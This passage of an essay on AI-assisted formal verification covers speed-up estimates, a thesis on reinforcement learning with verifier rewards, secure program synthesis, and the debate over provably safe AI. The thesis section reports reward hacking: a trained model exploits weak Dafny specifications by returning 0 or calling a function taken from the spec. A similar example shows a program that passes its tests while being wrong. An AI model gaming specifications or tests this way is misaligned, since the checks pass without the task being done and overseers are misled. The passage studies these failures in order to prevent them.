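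The claimed 350-fold speed-up compares the 15 hours with an estimate of manual effort, since nobody translated the book by hand. Theorem Labs estimated three person-months for the translation by dividing 25,000 lines of Lean by a rate of 100,000 lines a year. It estimated 2.5 person-years for the proofs, using the median rate of past projects such as seL4 and CompCert, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. The total of 2.75 person-years is about 5,500 working hours, or roughly 370 times the 15 hours.

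The figure for the proofs is unreliable because it depends on which lines one counts. The historical rate measures lines of program, not lines of proof. Applying it to the book's 6,000 lines of Rocq statements gives 2.3 person-years, close to the published figure. Theorem Labs says it applied the rate to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. Applying it to the 25,000 lines of Lean would give almost 10. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the software that ran the agents. Excluding that work is reasonable for someone who will reuse the generator on many codebases, but it exaggerates the saving on this one.

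Translation suits this method because the original program already defines what the new one must do. A person reviews the generator once, no matter how many programs it is then used on. Refactoring and optimisation have the same advantage, since they should also leave behaviour unchanged. However, using the original program as the standard also preserves its mistakes.

Theorem Labs expects the idea to spread, because many new features in a large codebase are variations on old ones. But no earlier program determines what "remove the duplicates" should mean, and most requests for new software involve a choice like this. The property "doesn't crash" applies to many programs without being rewritten for each, but few other useful properties do.

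### Verifier feedback as a reward

A verifier can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from tests, an incorrect program can easily score well. For example, if the tests for a square root program use N = 8, 9 and 10, a program that returns 2 for 8 and 3 for everything else passes them all. A verifier rejects it because the postcondition has to hold for every N.

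But a verifier rewards any program that meets the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on Dafny versions of programming exercises. A program earned full reward if it verified and partial reward if it only compiled. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, then fell to 0.539 while the reward on training tasks kept rising.

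Tan inspected the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks and found that some of the progress came from "specification hacking". One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, and the model wrote an incorrect program that returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that computed the area, so the model called that function. The farm program is correct, but rewarding it teaches the model to look for answers in the specification.

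Tan filtered out such tasks by having Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the intended problem and how much of the answer they gave away. Only 1,149 tasks remained, including 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first experiment. On the filtered tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

A second system used a model with 30 billion parameters, which had up to four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for success was 1 on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and a quarter less each time after that. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier brought a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after. Tan also compares the 31.1% with the smaller model's 9.7%, but acknowledges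 that the second system had a larger model, more attempts and a different measure of success. The rise from 5.4% is better evidence that training helped.

Training mostly improved the model's first attempts at writing Dafny and hardly taught it to repair a proof. Of 320 logged runs on held-out tasks, 90 produced a verified program, 87 of them on the first try. In the training logs, more than half of the runs that began with a failure later produced empty or nearly empty answers.

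Filtering also made training harder, because this method compares answers to the same task and learns little if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each answer verifies with probability p, a group of K answers contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^K − (1−p)^K.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that four answers include both a success and a failure is 87.5% when p = 0.5 but only about 8% when p = 0.02. Weak specifications had supplied many of the easy successes. Without those specifications, Tan had 919 training tasks, many of them too hard for the model.

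The other half of the thesis improved how the model searched for Lean proofs, without changing the model itself. The system split a hard problem into smaller goals, gave each to a separate model call, and combined the results. On a pilot set, this raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. It also solved 7 of 42 VERINA tasks that were previously unsolved.

If a model writes the specification as well as the program, a reward for proofs alone is even easier to exploit, because every program that terminates satisfies the postcondition "true". The reward must therefore also measure what the specification rules out. For an integer square root program with N = 10, the specification could be tested on the wrong answers 0, 1, 2 and 4. The full postcondition, r² ≤ N < (r+1)², rejects all four, while r² ≤ N rejects only 4, so multiplying the reward by the share rejected would cut the weaker version's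 score to a quarter. The test would also have to confirm that the specification accepts valid inputs and correct answers, or a model could earn the reward with a vacuous proof.

### Secure program synthesis

Von Hippel, Simon Henniger, Quinn Dougherty and a fourth author want AI systems to produce secure programs with proofs as a matter of routine. They call the problem secure program synthesis, which is also the name of the topic page, LessWrong's *Secure Program Synthesis*, that lists their work. The task is to produce a program S, a specification φ of what it means for S to be secure, and a proof P that S satisfies φ:

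P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

They argue that nobody can write φ independently of S, because φ must refer to what S does. Vericoding benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the function's name, inputs and outputs in advance. They also reject the distinction between security and correctness. Attackers combine behaviours that each look harmless, so any unintended behaviour may become part of an attack.

They say the problem remains unsolved mainly because specifications are hard to write. A specification may cover one kind of attack and miss another, or assume too much about the hardware. They cite the bugs in Cryspen's verified library as an example. They expect progress to come mostly from better ways of asking people what they want, much as TiCoder does.

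They also doubt that AI systems built for mathematics will automatically be good at verifying software. A mathematical theorem is usually short and may need an ingenious idea, while a theorem about software usually needs only elementary steps but its statement involves the whole codebase. Developers also change specifications often and want a new proof quickly each time. They concede that one recent AI-written proof in mathematics ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the difference may be smaller than they think. The 6.5 million lines that DeepMind's agents wrote about Signal are further evidence that models can manage very large proofs.

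Their objection about ordinary software is harder to dismiss. Researchers tend to verify self-contained systems with clear requirements, such as voting software. A note-taking app or chat program depends on outside systems such as payment processors and logging services, and it is much less clear what would make it correct. The large proofs of late 2026 don't answer this objection, because they concerned encryption, libraries that crash on bad input, and arithmetic on graphics processors.

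The last obstacle is money. The manager of a four-person startup has little reason to pay now to avoid a vulnerability a year later. Benchify itself abandoned a code-review product based on formal methods for similar reasons. The authors hope that giving each AI agent in a group a formal specification for its part of the program, much as in refinement, will eventually make development faster. They call this a "pet theory" and offer no measurements.

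### The dispute over provable safety

Some advocates hope to prove much more than the security of individual programs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They say this is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled systems. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark has also suggested that general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

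*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Its main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check the lander's software for internal bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

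The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesise DNA. The essay argues that proving a machine can't produce anything harmful would require simulating a virus in a human body for years, which is far beyond current science. A commenter replied that the original proposal included a narrower guarantee that a machine can't make specified pathogens. Software could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that the software never lets a listed sequence through. Such a proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or a machine whose owner had replaced the software.

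Some advocates propose adding a formal model of the world, so that a proof can cover an AI system's effects as well as its code. The maintainer of Hypothesis, a Python testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. This is difficult even when the relevant world is only software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the proof would need an accurate model of that database, including its bugs.

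Omohundro has replied that he is mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI systems. He wants engineers to design software and hardware to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. An untrusted AI could then submit a design with a proof, as in proof-carrying code.

The two sides are much closer on this narrower goal. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes verifying code as worthwhile, especially since AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment facilities. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel claims only that formal oversight solves some safety problems. It would not, for example, stop a company from using AI in ways that make money but harm society.

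A guarantee about one component can still be valuable if the rest of the system depends on it. For example, if an AI assistant is allowed to use only one employee's mailbox, a proof about the access-control software could show that no request from the assistant opens another mailbox, whoever trained it. The assistant could still send a damaging message from the mailbox it is allowed to use.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* recommends proofs for access control, memory isolation and cryptographic boundaries. An attacker needs only one good bug, so a defender has to find them all, and AI has made the search much easier. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of AI models, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, whose business is verification, goes too far in calling a proof "the last patch you need", since the theorems about lean-zip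 didn't rule out two bugs that attackers could find. But a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs in the part it covers, which another month of patching can't do.

Small components also take less work to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* extrapolates from seL4 to estimate that verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, assuming the work grows with the square of the code's length. Its forecast that AI will make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years looks pessimistic now that DeepMind has verified parts of libsignal in four weeks.

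Easier proofs won't make people use verified software, however. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, but it never came close to replacing the unverified OpenSSL. One reason is that developers would have to rewrite other programs to call it. AI could do much of that rewriting, but the operators of a water plant may still be reluctant to replace software that works.
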